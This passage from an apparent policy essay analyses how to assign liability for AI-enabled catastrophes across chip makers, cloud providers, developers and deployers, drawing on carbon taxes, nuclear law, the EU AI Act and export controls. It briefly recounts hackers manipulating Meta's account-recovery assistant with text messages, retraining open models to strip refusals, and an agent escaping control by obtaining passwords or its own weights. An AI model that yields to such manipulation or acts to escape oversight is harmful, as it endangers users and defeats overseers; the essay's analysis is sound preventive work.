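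Companies might do some of this checking themselves. Suppose each of the four pays a quarter of the harm. If the deployer quietly dropped its precaution, expected harm would rise from $50 million to $100 million, and each of the other three would pay another $12.5 million. They would have a good reason to demand audits and to stop supplying a careless deployer. A developer that serves its model over the internet can cut off the deployer's access. The chip maker has the same financial reason to act but far less information about the deployer.

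Monitoring has the same weakness as other precautions, though. A company that pays for an audit gets only a quarter of the benefit, so each of the three may wait for another to pay. Under a full charge, each would lose $50 million if the deployer dropped its precaution, so each would have a much stronger reason to pay for the audit on its own.

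## The case for charging the company at the point of control

Charging the company at the point of control puts the whole risk in its account and leaves the other companies' accounts at zero. The accounts then add up to the right total, as they do with split shares, and the charged company gets the full benefit of its own precautions, as it does under a full charge. But the other companies have no reason of their own to take precautions. How much this matters depends on which company the rule-maker picks and whether that company can get the others to act.

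### The cheapest precaution

Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Calabresi and Hirschoff's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) relies on this idea and compares their own test for strict liability with the Learned Hand test. Under the Hand test, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, so it has to know which precautions were available and what they cost. A court that charges the cheapest cost avoider has less to work out, because it only has to identify that party and can let it choose the precaution.

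In the running example, whichever company the regulator charges will halve its own failure rate, because doing so removes $50 million of expected harm from its bill. The results differ only in what the precaution costs, in millions of dollars a year:

| Company charged | Cost of its precaution | Remaining expected harm | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Cloud provider | 10 | 50 | 60 |
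| Developer | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Deployer | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The deployer is the cheapest cost avoider. Charging it alone gives a total of $55 million, the same as dividing the risk into equal quarters and $15 million more than the lowest possible total. Charging the chip maker alone is the worst choice, but the total is still less than the $100 million that society loses if nobody acts.

The cheapest cost avoider can change with the number of companies in a layer. Suppose twenty deployers use the same model and the same cloud provider, each carries a twentieth of the $100 million, and each must still spend $5 million to halve its own failure rate. Doing so would save a deployer only $2.5 million, so none of them acts and the total stays at $100 million. The developer's precaution protects all twenty products, so charging the developer still gives a total of $70 million, and charging the cloud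 provider still gives $60 million.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a similar argument in *Regulating AI Agents* about content that a model should never produce. They think preventing such output in the model itself is more reliable than making every company that builds on the model add its own overlapping safeguard.

### Taxing carbon where it is easiest to count

A rule-maker can also charge the company whose contribution is easiest to measure, even if another company will make the reductions. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) recommend this for an American carbon tax, which they would collect "upstream", close to where the fuel comes out of the ground, instead of "downstream" at the chimney or exhaust pipe.

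Taxing fuel upstream involves far fewer taxpayers than taxing it where it is burned. When they wrote, the United States had about 146 oil refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles. It had almost 450,000 natural gas wells, but the 500 largest operators produced more than 93% of the gas. They calculated that an upstream tax on fewer than 3,000 taxpayers could cover 80% of the country's emissions, and that a modest extra expense would raise coverage to nearly 90%.

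Two facts make this possible. First, a unit of fuel emits the same amount of carbon wherever it burns, so the government can tax the fuel instead of measuring emissions at the chimney. The main exceptions are carbon that somebody captures and stores, and fuel that ends up in products such as tar. Second, the effects of a tax don't depend on which company pays it. Suppose the gas supplier of the power station in the earlier example pays $100 for every tonne its gas will emit, and raises its price to match. The station then pays an extra $100,000 for the gas behind its 1,000 tonnes. If the data centre cuts its electricity use by a tenth, the station buys less gas and avoids $10,000 of that cost. As long as each company passes the tax on in its prices, the data centre has the same reason to save electricity as if it paid the tax itself.

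Some supporters of downstream taxes reply that people respond more to a tax they can see. Metcalf and Weisbach doubt that this matters much for carbon, since petrol companies would probably advertise the tax, and power companies and factories watch their fuel costs anyway. But when they wrote, no carbon pricing scheme was upstream. The European Union's scheme charged large power stations and factories, possibly because governments wanted to leave out transport, where fuel taxes were already high.

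Although chip makers resemble fuel suppliers, a chip doesn't contain a fixed amount of risk. The same processor can be used to filter spam or to plan an attack on a power grid, and a tax on chips would raise the price of both uses equally. A regulator could count chips much more easily than it could estimate the probability of an attack, but the tax wouldn't fall if the deployer improved its safeguard. It would therefore discourage computing in general without making any of it safer. The regulator could offer refunds for good safeguards, much as a carbon tax might for captured carbon, but it would then have to inspect the safeguards, which is the work that an upstream tax is supposed to avoid.

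Metcalf and Weisbach's rule for deciding how many sources to tax is more useful for AI. They would keep adding sources until the benefit of the next one is no greater than the cost of administering it. Suppose it costs $6 million a year to assess each company that a regulator charges. Charging only the deployer then costs society $61 million, and a full charge on all four companies costs $64 million. Charging the deployer and the cloud provider each for the whole risk costs only $52 million, though it still records the same risk twice. The cloud provider is worth adding because its precaution saves society $15 million. It isn't worth adding the developer or the chip maker, because neither takes a precaution even under a full charge.

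### Nuclear operators and their suppliers

Nuclear law already charges the company at the point of control. The main European treaty dates from 1960, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) gives the text with later amendments. Under the treaty, the operator of a nuclear plant alone is liable for accidents there, without any proof of fault. Lawyers call this channelling, and it means that someone harmed by a faulty valve can't sue the company that made it.

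The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official explanation of the treaty, gives two primary reasons for holding the nuclear operator liable instead of its suppliers. Suppliers don't need their own cover, so insurers can commit all their capacity to the operator, and victims avoid long disputes over which company was to blame. It also describes operators as being in the best position to ensure safety, which is close to the cheapest-cost-avoider argument.

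For the same reason, the treaty generally stops operators from reclaiming compensation from their suppliers. Otherwise, according to the same explanation, every supplier would have to insure against a risk that the operator's policy already covers, and victims would gain nothing from the extra expense. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its commentary on a similar 1963 treaty, calls this "a costly duplication of insurance". The drafters were therefore worried about a form of double counting, in which several policies cover one accident.

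The argument is convincing about compensation. If each company in the running example had to insure itself against the full $100 billion of damage, insurers would have to provide $400 billion of cover for an attack that could cost at most $100 billion. But it has little bearing on prevention, because a company that makes valves, for example, has less reason to check them if it will never have to pay for an accident.

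The suppliers also had some bargaining power. According to the IAEA, suppliers of nuclear fuel and equipment were reluctant to deliver to European countries in the 1950s while their liability was undefined and possibly unlimited. Exporting governments had similar fears. Governments adopted channelling partly to get the industry started, so its adoption doesn't prove that operators alone could best prevent accidents.

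The treaty also settles some questions that would arise under an AI rule. A public authority decides who the operator is, usually by issuing a licence, and the courts have to accept its decision. A similar rule would stop the deployer, developer and cloud provider from each claiming that one of the others operated the system. If somebody steals nuclear material, the plant it came from usually remains liable. When one plant sends material to another, the sender is liable until the receiver takes over, because the sender packed the material.

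The Nuclear Energy Agency describes two exceptions to the ban on reclaiming compensation. An operator can recover money from an individual who deliberately caused the damage, but not from that person's employer, and from a supplier that has expressly agreed to this in a contract. The United States reaches much the same result differently. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, other parties can also be legally liable under American law, but the operator has to cover what they owe.

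### Supplier liability in India

India's nuclear liability law of 2010 took a different approach, under which the operator paid victims first, up to a cap. It could then reclaim the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract didn't mention this. *SHANTI Act*, a publication by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls the suppliers' liability open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market.

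The law came two years after an agreement between India and the United States that was supposed to open up nuclear trade. *Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that foreign vendors considered the risk commercially unviable. In 2015, the Obama administration tried to solve the problem with an insurance pool, but companies thought the insurance cost too much and still left them exposed. The treaty drafters had predicted something close to this. Suppliers would have had to buy cover for a risk that operators already insured, and they stayed away instead.

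India's parliament replaced the law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if somebody intended to cause the damage. The cap on the operator's own liability ranges from about $12 million to $360 million, depending on the reactor's size. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's figures, the cap doubled for the largest reactors but fell by at least half for those with a thermal power of 1,500 megawatts or less.

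Critics object mainly to the caps. Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, expects them to be far too low for a moderate or major accident, and points out that victims can no longer sue operators under other Indian laws. Oak and Budhwar (2026), in *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, are more favourable to the reform, but note that liability costs from the Fukushima disaster were over six times the highest cap. They also question whether the cap should depend on a reactor's size, since the damage depends on factors like how many people live nearby. The government must cover losses above the caps, so a serious accident could cost taxpayers a great deal.

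India's experience is fairly good evidence that suppliers will avoid a market where they have to carry a risk that somebody else already carries. A full charge could similarly lead the companies in the running example to withdraw a worthwhile product. But liability wasn't the only obstacle in India. The state had a monopoly on running nuclear plants, and CSIS puts the price of nuclear electricity at about 6 rupees per kilowatt-hour, against 3.1 to 3.5 rupees in recent auctions for solar power with storage. India's experience also can't show whether liable suppliers would have built safer reactors, because the American and French sales that the law discouraged didn't go ahead.

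Sharma points out that operators can still ask suppliers to accept liability by contract. A vendor that refused to sell in India when the law made it liable will probably also refuse to sign such a contract. If so, the change in the law has permanently moved the risk to operators and taxpayers.

### One liable developer

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for developers of the most advanced AI models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap set by law. Developers would also have to buy insurance.

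Trout chooses developers because economic studies find that they are usually the cheapest cost avoiders. According to these studies, the company operating an AI system can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator. In the running example, the total is $70 million if the developer is charged and $55 million if the deployer is. Those costs are invented, so they aren't evidence against the studies, but a deployer's monitoring for suspicious users might remain cheap and effective however autonomous the model is.

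Trout argues that a cap on developers' liability would let victims collect more than they can now, if it were well above what developers own and were combined with compulsory insurance. The cap appears to favor developers, but every company's liability already has a limit, because a bankrupt company can't pay. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly reduce how much AI they develop.

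A $200 billion cap would change nothing in the running example, where an attack does $100 billion of damage, but a much lower one would. The developer's $20 million precaution reduces the yearly probability of an attack by 0.0005, so it pays for itself only if

$$0.0005 \times \text{cap} > \$20 \text{ million},$$

which requires a cap above $40 billion. Below that, a developer that carried the whole liability would still leave its safeguard as it was. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make the related point that a cap on liability does nothing to limit the harm itself.

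Compulsory insurance would turn a small chance of a ruinous bill into a yearly premium, which is harder for a developer to ignore. Trout thinks this matters especially for AI because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risks. Insurers would also have to study the risks and inspect the companies, as they do in the American nuclear industry. One mutual insurer there requires its members to join an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When managers at one power company ignored warnings, that body took the warnings to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

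Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) discusses industries where insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to treat safety as box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance would work best for AI if a single specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers, covered only catastrophic risks, but doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without legislation. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and so has an interest in the conclusion, although the company didn't fund the research.

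*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* raises a more basic objection to making any one company liable, which is that a company carrying the full burden will be liable for things it doesn't know about and can't change. The paper's preferred approach keeps the business using the AI primarily responsible, but also holds other companies responsible according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which operates at several layers of the chain, funded the research.

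Supporters of channelling can answer that a nuclear operator can't see inside every valve either, but it can choose its suppliers, inspect their work and write its requirements into their contracts. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operator's own security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise be responsible when other people misuse their systems. Both replies depend on the liable company having some control over the others.

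### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives companies different duties depending on their role. Providers of general-purpose models are developers in the four-layer chain. The deployer layer includes both providers of AI systems, who typically build a product for a particular purpose, and deployers, who use a system in their own work. The Act's roles don't cover chip makers or cloud providers unless they also build or use AI.

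Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to do so. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers that follow the code must always examine four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also have to test the model as part of a larger system with tools, and hold back its release if the risk is unacceptable. Companies that provide systems for "high-risk" uses, such as education or the courts, have to make them accurate, robust and secure. Deployers of these systems have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and keeping a person in charge.

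The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but in June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In late 2026, most of the Act's burden therefore falls on developers, even though the Act is designed to divide the work among companies along the supply chain.

Companies can also move from one role to another. If a company changes the purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk, that company becomes its provider. Under another amendment from June 2026, the original provider then has to hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known weaknesses and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a disclaimer in the terms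 of service won't keep a company from being the high-risk provider if the rest of its material suggests that high-risk uses are feasible and likely.

A separate test applies to changes to a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, limits the new provider's duties to the modification. For example, the new provider would add details of any new training data to the existing documentation.

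Charging a company only for the risk its modification adds would avoid double counting. Suppose a company retrains the model in the running example to refuse fewer dangerous requests, which raises the developer's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 and the yearly risk from 0.001 to 0.005. The original developer could keep the 0.001 and the company could take the other 0.004. But weakening a model's refusals takes much less computing than training the model. If the original training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the company would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> to become a provider. A charge based on this threshold would leave the 0.004 with the original developer or with nobody.

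### Paying the other companies to act

A control-point charge can achieve the best possible result if the company that pays it can also pay the others to take precautions. If the developer in the running example is charged for the whole risk, it can pay the deployer $5 million to act, which cuts the charge by $50 million, and then pay the cloud provider $10 million, which cuts it by another $25 million. The developer's own precaution would then cost more than it saved, so the developer doesn't take it. The developer spends $40 million in all, $15 million on precautions and $25 million on the charge, which is also the total cost to society.

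If the regulator instead charged the chip maker, the cloud provider or the deployer, that company would pay for the same two precautions. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which says that if bargaining is free and easy, who is liable doesn't affect efficiency, so the outcome would be just as efficient even if the regulator picked the wrong company.

In practice, companies find it easiest to bargain with their direct partners. The next table assumes that chip makers deal only with cloud providers, cloud providers with chip makers and developers, and deployers only with developers. It shows society's total in millions of dollars a year:

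| Company charged | No deals | Deals with direct partners | Deals with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Cloud provider | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Developer | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Deployer | 55 | 50 | 40 |

If companies can make deals only with their neighbours in the chain, the developer is the best one to charge, though it is a poor choice if they can't make deals at all. Its neighbours are the two companies that ought to act, and it needs to know only which precautions to buy from them. This is probably a stronger argument for Trout's proposal than the claim that developers are the cheapest cost avoiders. The result depends on the shape of the chain. If the deployer rented its own servers from the same cloud provider, it could also make both deals, and charging it would work just as well.

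The developer would have to check that it was getting what it paid for, and it would have a strong reason to because it would carry the whole charge. A developer with thousands of deployers can't negotiate with each one, but it can put the same safety requirements in every contract and cut off deployers who break them.

Bargaining power can affect who pays for a precaution without affecting whether it happens. The cloud provider knows that the developer's only sensible alternative is its own $20 million precaution, so it could demand almost $20 million for screening that costs it $10 million. Society's total would still be $40 million. If the two couldn't agree on a price, the developer would improve its own safeguard instead and the total would be $50 million. A small deployer might not even get to negotiate, because a large cloud provider has little reason to change its procedures for one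 small customer.

A powerful company can also use a contract to pass on its liability. Gardhouse and colleagues mention that in the United States, software companies shifted the job of managing risks onto their users, who often had less practical control. If the developer in the running example made the deployer repay the whole charge, the deployer would improve its own safeguard and the total would be $55 million, which is better than the $70 million when the developer acts alone. However, this works only if the deployer can pay.

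Suppose instead that the companies pay after an attack, and that the deployer has promised to cover the developer's liability but owns only $1 billion. The deployer can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million a year, and it won't spend $5 million to halve that loss. The developer won't spend anything either if it believes the promise. A regulator could require the deployer to insure its promise, but if the developer also had to carry insurance, two policies would again cover the same attack. Forbidding developers from passing on liability for catastrophes would be simpler.

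### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these options. It has no paid relationship with the people who run the model and can't cut them off. It can attach conditions to the download, but an attacker will ignore them. People can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Suppose somebody does this in the running example, so that the developer's safeguard always fails. The yearly risk rises tenfold to 0.01, and the expected harm rises to $1 billion. If the developer were charged for the whole risk, it would owe $1 billion a year and could do almost nothing to reduce the bill after publication. The charge could influence only what the developer did before publication, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or deciding not to publish.

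The charge should arguably discourage developers from releasing weights, because the developer is the last company that can keep them out of an attacker's hands. But a developer that gives its model away receives little of the benefit, so the charge could also stop releases that are worth more than their expected harm. If a model were worth $1.5 billion a year to the people who downloaded it and the developer earned nothing, a $1 billion charge for expected harm would stop the release.

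Charging the deployer would work better for legitimate businesses. A deployer that chose the version without refusals would owe $1 billion a year instead of $100 million, which would give it a very strong reason to keep the refusals. But an attacker who downloads the model doesn't need a deployer. If he rents computing power, the cloud provider is the only company that still deals with him directly, and if he owns the hardware, no company does.

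A compromise could follow the nuclear rule on transport, under which a plant that sends out nuclear material generally remains liable until another operator takes over. A developer could likewise remain liable for downloaded copies of its model, unless another company registers as a copy's operator and insures it. Each copy would then appear in only one company's account at a time. The developer would still be responsible for every unregistered copy, including the attacker's.

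## Which companies in the chain can reduce the risk

Charging a company for a joint risk improves safety only if the company can reduce that risk. To stop an attack, a company must recognise and refuse a dangerous customer or request. It must also be hard to replace, since an attacker it turns away may go to a rival. Chip makers have few rivals but see very little of what people do with their chips. Deployers see much more of how people use their products, but an attacker can often find another product.

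### Chip makers

A chip maker can reduce the risk mainly by refusing sales. It knows who is ordering, how many chips they want and where to send them, although a reseller can hide the eventual owner. It loses most of its control on delivery unless it has built in a way to locate or disable the chips.

One chip maker's refusal to sell may not achieve much if the buyer can turn to another maker or buy used chips. A government licence requirement is stronger because it covers many sellers at once. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and has been tightening those on advanced chips since October 2022.

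Export licences for chips can also influence the companies that buy them. BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sets conditions for exporting certain chips to China. One requires the buyer to check its own customers rigorously, to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Another limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers.

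Until November, however, a company that couldn't import advanced chips could often rent them abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009 that export controls didn't apply to cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that couldn't be shipped to China without a licence.

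### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places also count. American export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a seller can't safely ignore obvious signs.

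The rule also applies when a data centre buys chips for permitted customers and later starts renting them to restricted ones. The operator may then need a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The chip maker is therefore responsible for what it knows when it sells the chips, and whoever holds them later is responsible for changes in their use. Data centres that already served restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

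"Significant" means a total score of more than 12 million on a measure called total processing performance. For one chip, the score is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ chips},$$

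or about 95 servers with eight chips each. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at which California's law on the most powerful models applies. The threshold is therefore low enough to make it hard for a restricted company to train such a model in one foreign data centre. The rule also adds up the computing in linked data centres, which share work and data as a single system. An operator might still be able to stay below the threshold by keeping its sites separate.

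The rule does much less about people who run an existing model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and would fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on one eight-chip H100 server. That server is about 1% of the threshold. The rule also doesn't restrict an attacker who rents the server from within the United States. It may slow the spread of powerful new models, but it isn't designed to stop attacks like the one in the running example.

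### Cloud providers

A cloud provider keeps control of its chips after a customer starts using them. It can check who the customer is, limit how many chips they rent, look for unusual activity and close the account.

It can also report large training runs without looking at the customer's code. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of their top speed. The number of calculations is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of it in use and the time in seconds:

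$$10{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3 \times 10^{25}.$$

The provider knows the first two numbers and the time, and can estimate the remaining one. A customer could try to avoid a report by splitting the work among several providers, but this would probably slow the training run, because the chips in a large run have to exchange data constantly.

A government would learn from these reports who is building powerful models, but very little about who is misusing them. Eight H100s running for a day at the same 40% utilization perform about one hundred-thousandth of the calculations in that training run. A reporting threshold low enough to include that amount of computing would also include thousands of ordinary businesses.

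A cloud provider would learn more by inspecting its customers' work, but customers use rented computers to process medical records, trade secrets and other confidential material. Many would leave a provider that inspected it, and confidential computing can make inspection impossible. Identity checks don't stop an attacker who has stolen a legitimate customer's password. They also miss an attacker who uses a deployer's product, because that attacker never opens a cloud account and the provider sees only the deployer. Closing the deployer's account would stop the attacker, but also cut off everyone else who uses the product.

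Switching is a further problem. A customer that needs 10,000 connected chips has few places to go, whereas one that needs eight can try many providers. Suppose each provider's checks miss 20% of attackers, as in the running example, and a rejected attacker keeps applying elsewhere. If the checks are independent, the attacker's chance of finding a provider grows quickly:

| Providers the attacker can try | Each misses 20% | One improves to 10% | All improve to 10% |
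|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 63% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% | 65% |

With only one provider, halving the failure rate halves the attacker's chance, from 20% to 10%. With five providers, if only one halves its failure rate, the attacker's chance falls from 67% to 63%, so the precaution would hardly be worth paying for even if a regulator charged that provider for the whole risk. A rule that binds every provider would reduce the risk more. If providers also shared the names of people they rejected, and the attacker couldn't invent a new identity, the chance would fall back to 20% without any better checks. But sharing names would tell competitors about customers, some of whom will be innocent.

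### Developers

A developer can reduce the risk before anyone uses its model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests and test whether people can get around the refusals.

A developer that runs its model on computers it controls can screen requests and answers, suspend accounts, and fix a weakness in the model for everyone at once. It may also notice an attacker who spreads a plan across several products that use the model. However, it often knows who the deployer is but not who the deployer's users are, and a contract may stop it from storing their requests. It may therefore be unable to tell whether a question about how a power grid fails came from an engineer or an attacker.

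The developer's strongest power is probably its control over access to the model. It can delay release, offer the model only to vetted customers, or stop the model from using certain tools. Publishing the weights gives up nearly all of this control. The November chip rule also formally removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce. American export policy therefore now focuses much more on who can use the chips than on who can obtain a model.

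If no other model can help with an attack, a developer's refusal may prevent the attack altogether. Once a competitor offers or publishes a similar model with weaker safeguards, the attacker can switch. A developer that is ahead of its rivals therefore has unusual influence. It also has reason to fear that caution will lose it the lead, because safeguards that refuse too many legitimate requests drive away honest customers.

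### Deployers

A deployer chooses what an AI system may do in its setting. It can let a customer service assistant look up an order but not issue a refund, or make an employee approve each refund. It knows its users better than the developer does, can watch for unusual behaviour, and can turn the product off.

A 2026 attack on Instagram, one of the examples in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), shows the value of limiting an AI assistant's permissions. Meta was using an AI assistant to help people recover their accounts. In April, hackers found that they could use simple text messages to get the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, and then take the account over. They got into accounts belonging to the former Obama White House, a senior member of the US Space Force and the retailer Sephora. They defaced some accounts with pro-Iranian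 messages and offered others for sale.

Meta both developed and deployed the assistant, but it is more useful to look for the failure in how Meta deployed it. A better-trained model might have resisted the messages. But a simple rule outside the model, such as requiring confirmation from the account's old email address, would have protected most users even if the hackers tricked the model. A chip maker or an outside cloud provider could have done very little, since the attack consisted of a few ordinary-looking messages. Meta knew about the general risk before the attack, because it had told investors in January that people might trick its AI agents in this way.

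A deployer can also act when a system fails without an attacker. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023. The carmaker Nio expanded its risk disclosures in April 2026 after a recall involving AI software. In both cases, the deployer could fix the whole fleet at once, but the chip maker could not. A recall after an accident comes too late if the first accident is a catastrophe.

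Deployers vary widely in size and skill. A bank may employ a team to monitor its assistant day and night, while a start-up with five employees may not notice an attack until the next morning. A deployer that turns off its product loses revenue immediately, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If it only closes the attacker's account, the attacker can sign up to a competing product within minutes, often one built on the same model. When both products use the same model, its developer may be better placed than either deployer to recognise the attacker.

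These limits matter less if the AI system itself is the danger. An agent that escapes its operator's control can't go to a more permissive deployer unless it has already obtained money, passwords or a copy of its own weights. The company running the agent may be able to stop it in seconds by withdrawing its permissions. If the company doesn't, the cloud provider can shut down the machine.

### What experts think

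Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

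The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for 24 risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Responsibility was defined by how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it causes or contributes to the harm. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 84 said they had relevant expertise for weapons and cyberattacks.

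Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. "Governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, received the same ratings for most of the risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues describe the responsibility of infrastructure providers as "comparatively low". Elsewhere they say that deployers, infrastructure providers and users all bear moderate to high responsibility for many risks, so infrastructure providers' ratings were probably low only compared with those of developers and governments. The infrastructure category also combines suppliers of computing and data, so its ratings are of little help in distinguishing chip makers from cloud providers.

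Experts rated each actor separately, so the ratings don't need to add up to a fixed total, and an expert could give all seven actors a 5. If developers and regulators both receive a 5, that doesn't mean each has half the responsibility, and there is no reason to think a 4 represents twice as much responsibility as a 2. A regulator that turned the ratings into percentage shares would be using numbers the experts never gave.

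The ratings are also opinions about responsibility, not measurements of how much each actor can reduce the risk. An expert might give governments a 5 because they have a duty to protect the public, or give developers a 5 because they understand their models. The survey combined duty, ability and contribution in a single rating, and it had no question about which precautions would work. Only nine of the 227 experts who stated their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

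Saeri and colleagues defend the emphasis on developers by arguing that one model can assist with many kinds of harm, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once. They think deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst outcomes. Their argument is convincing when the danger is the knowledge inside a model, such as how to make a weapon, but weaker when the danger depends on permissions, as it did at Meta.

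The survey includes one estimate of how much precautions could help. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts on average gave a 21% probability that by 2030, weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the probability fell to 12%, a reduction of over 40%. The estimate covers every company and government together, so we can't tell how much of the reduction would come from any one layer. The experts may also have imagined different precautions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

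### What 1,901 incidents can tell us

Records of past incidents should be better evidence than opinions, but they rarely describe the whole supply chain. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They mainly wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the risks, so they focused on 1,901 incidents for which they could compare a company's financial filings from before and after. In half of these, the company hadn't disclosed the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident.

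The researchers also recorded who held each position in the chain. The deployer was whoever used the AI system under its own authority, and the provider was whoever developed it and offered it under its own name. The upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. These positions don't match the four layers exactly. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider, and the company that trained the model counts as the upstream provider.

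Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled the incidents using the database entries and linked news articles. A second model checked a tenth of them, and a person checked 100. The two models agreed closely about providers but less about deployers. Across three runs, their agreement scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and from 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. News reports apparently make it easier to tell whose product was involved than who was in charge of using it.

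In 1,706 (45%) of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, no organisation was named as having provided or deployed the AI. A victim of a deepfake scam may never find out which model made the video. A regulator who waited for an attack before looking for someone to charge could face the same problem.

Upstream providers appear rarely. Including them added only 53 incidents to the 1,901, six of them through NVIDIA. This is weak evidence that upstream companies have little influence, because the coding rules included a supplier only if its component failed or the harm acted through it. They would leave out a cloud provider that could have prevented harm by closing an attacker's account but didn't.

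Most of the incidents were also much smaller than a catastrophe. In one, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital. In another, Snapchat's chatbot posted a meaningless image that alarmed some users. These cases can reveal weaknesses that might matter in a larger disaster, such as excessive permissions or slow monitoring. But we can't use them to estimate how often those weaknesses would lead to thousands of deaths, because a catastrophe may require several rare failures at once.

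The selection of incidents makes this harder still. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 selected, partly because so many of the organisations involved are unknown. The smaller group therefore contains relatively few cases like the attack in the running example. It also leaves out companies that didn't file with the American securities regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Attacks that a company prevented usually don't appear in any database, so the records mostly cover failures of each layer's safeguards.

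### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published figures for how much each layer reduces the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate this, researchers would need to know how often each company's safeguard stops a realistic attack, what happens when the attacker tries again elsewhere, and how often several safeguards fail together.

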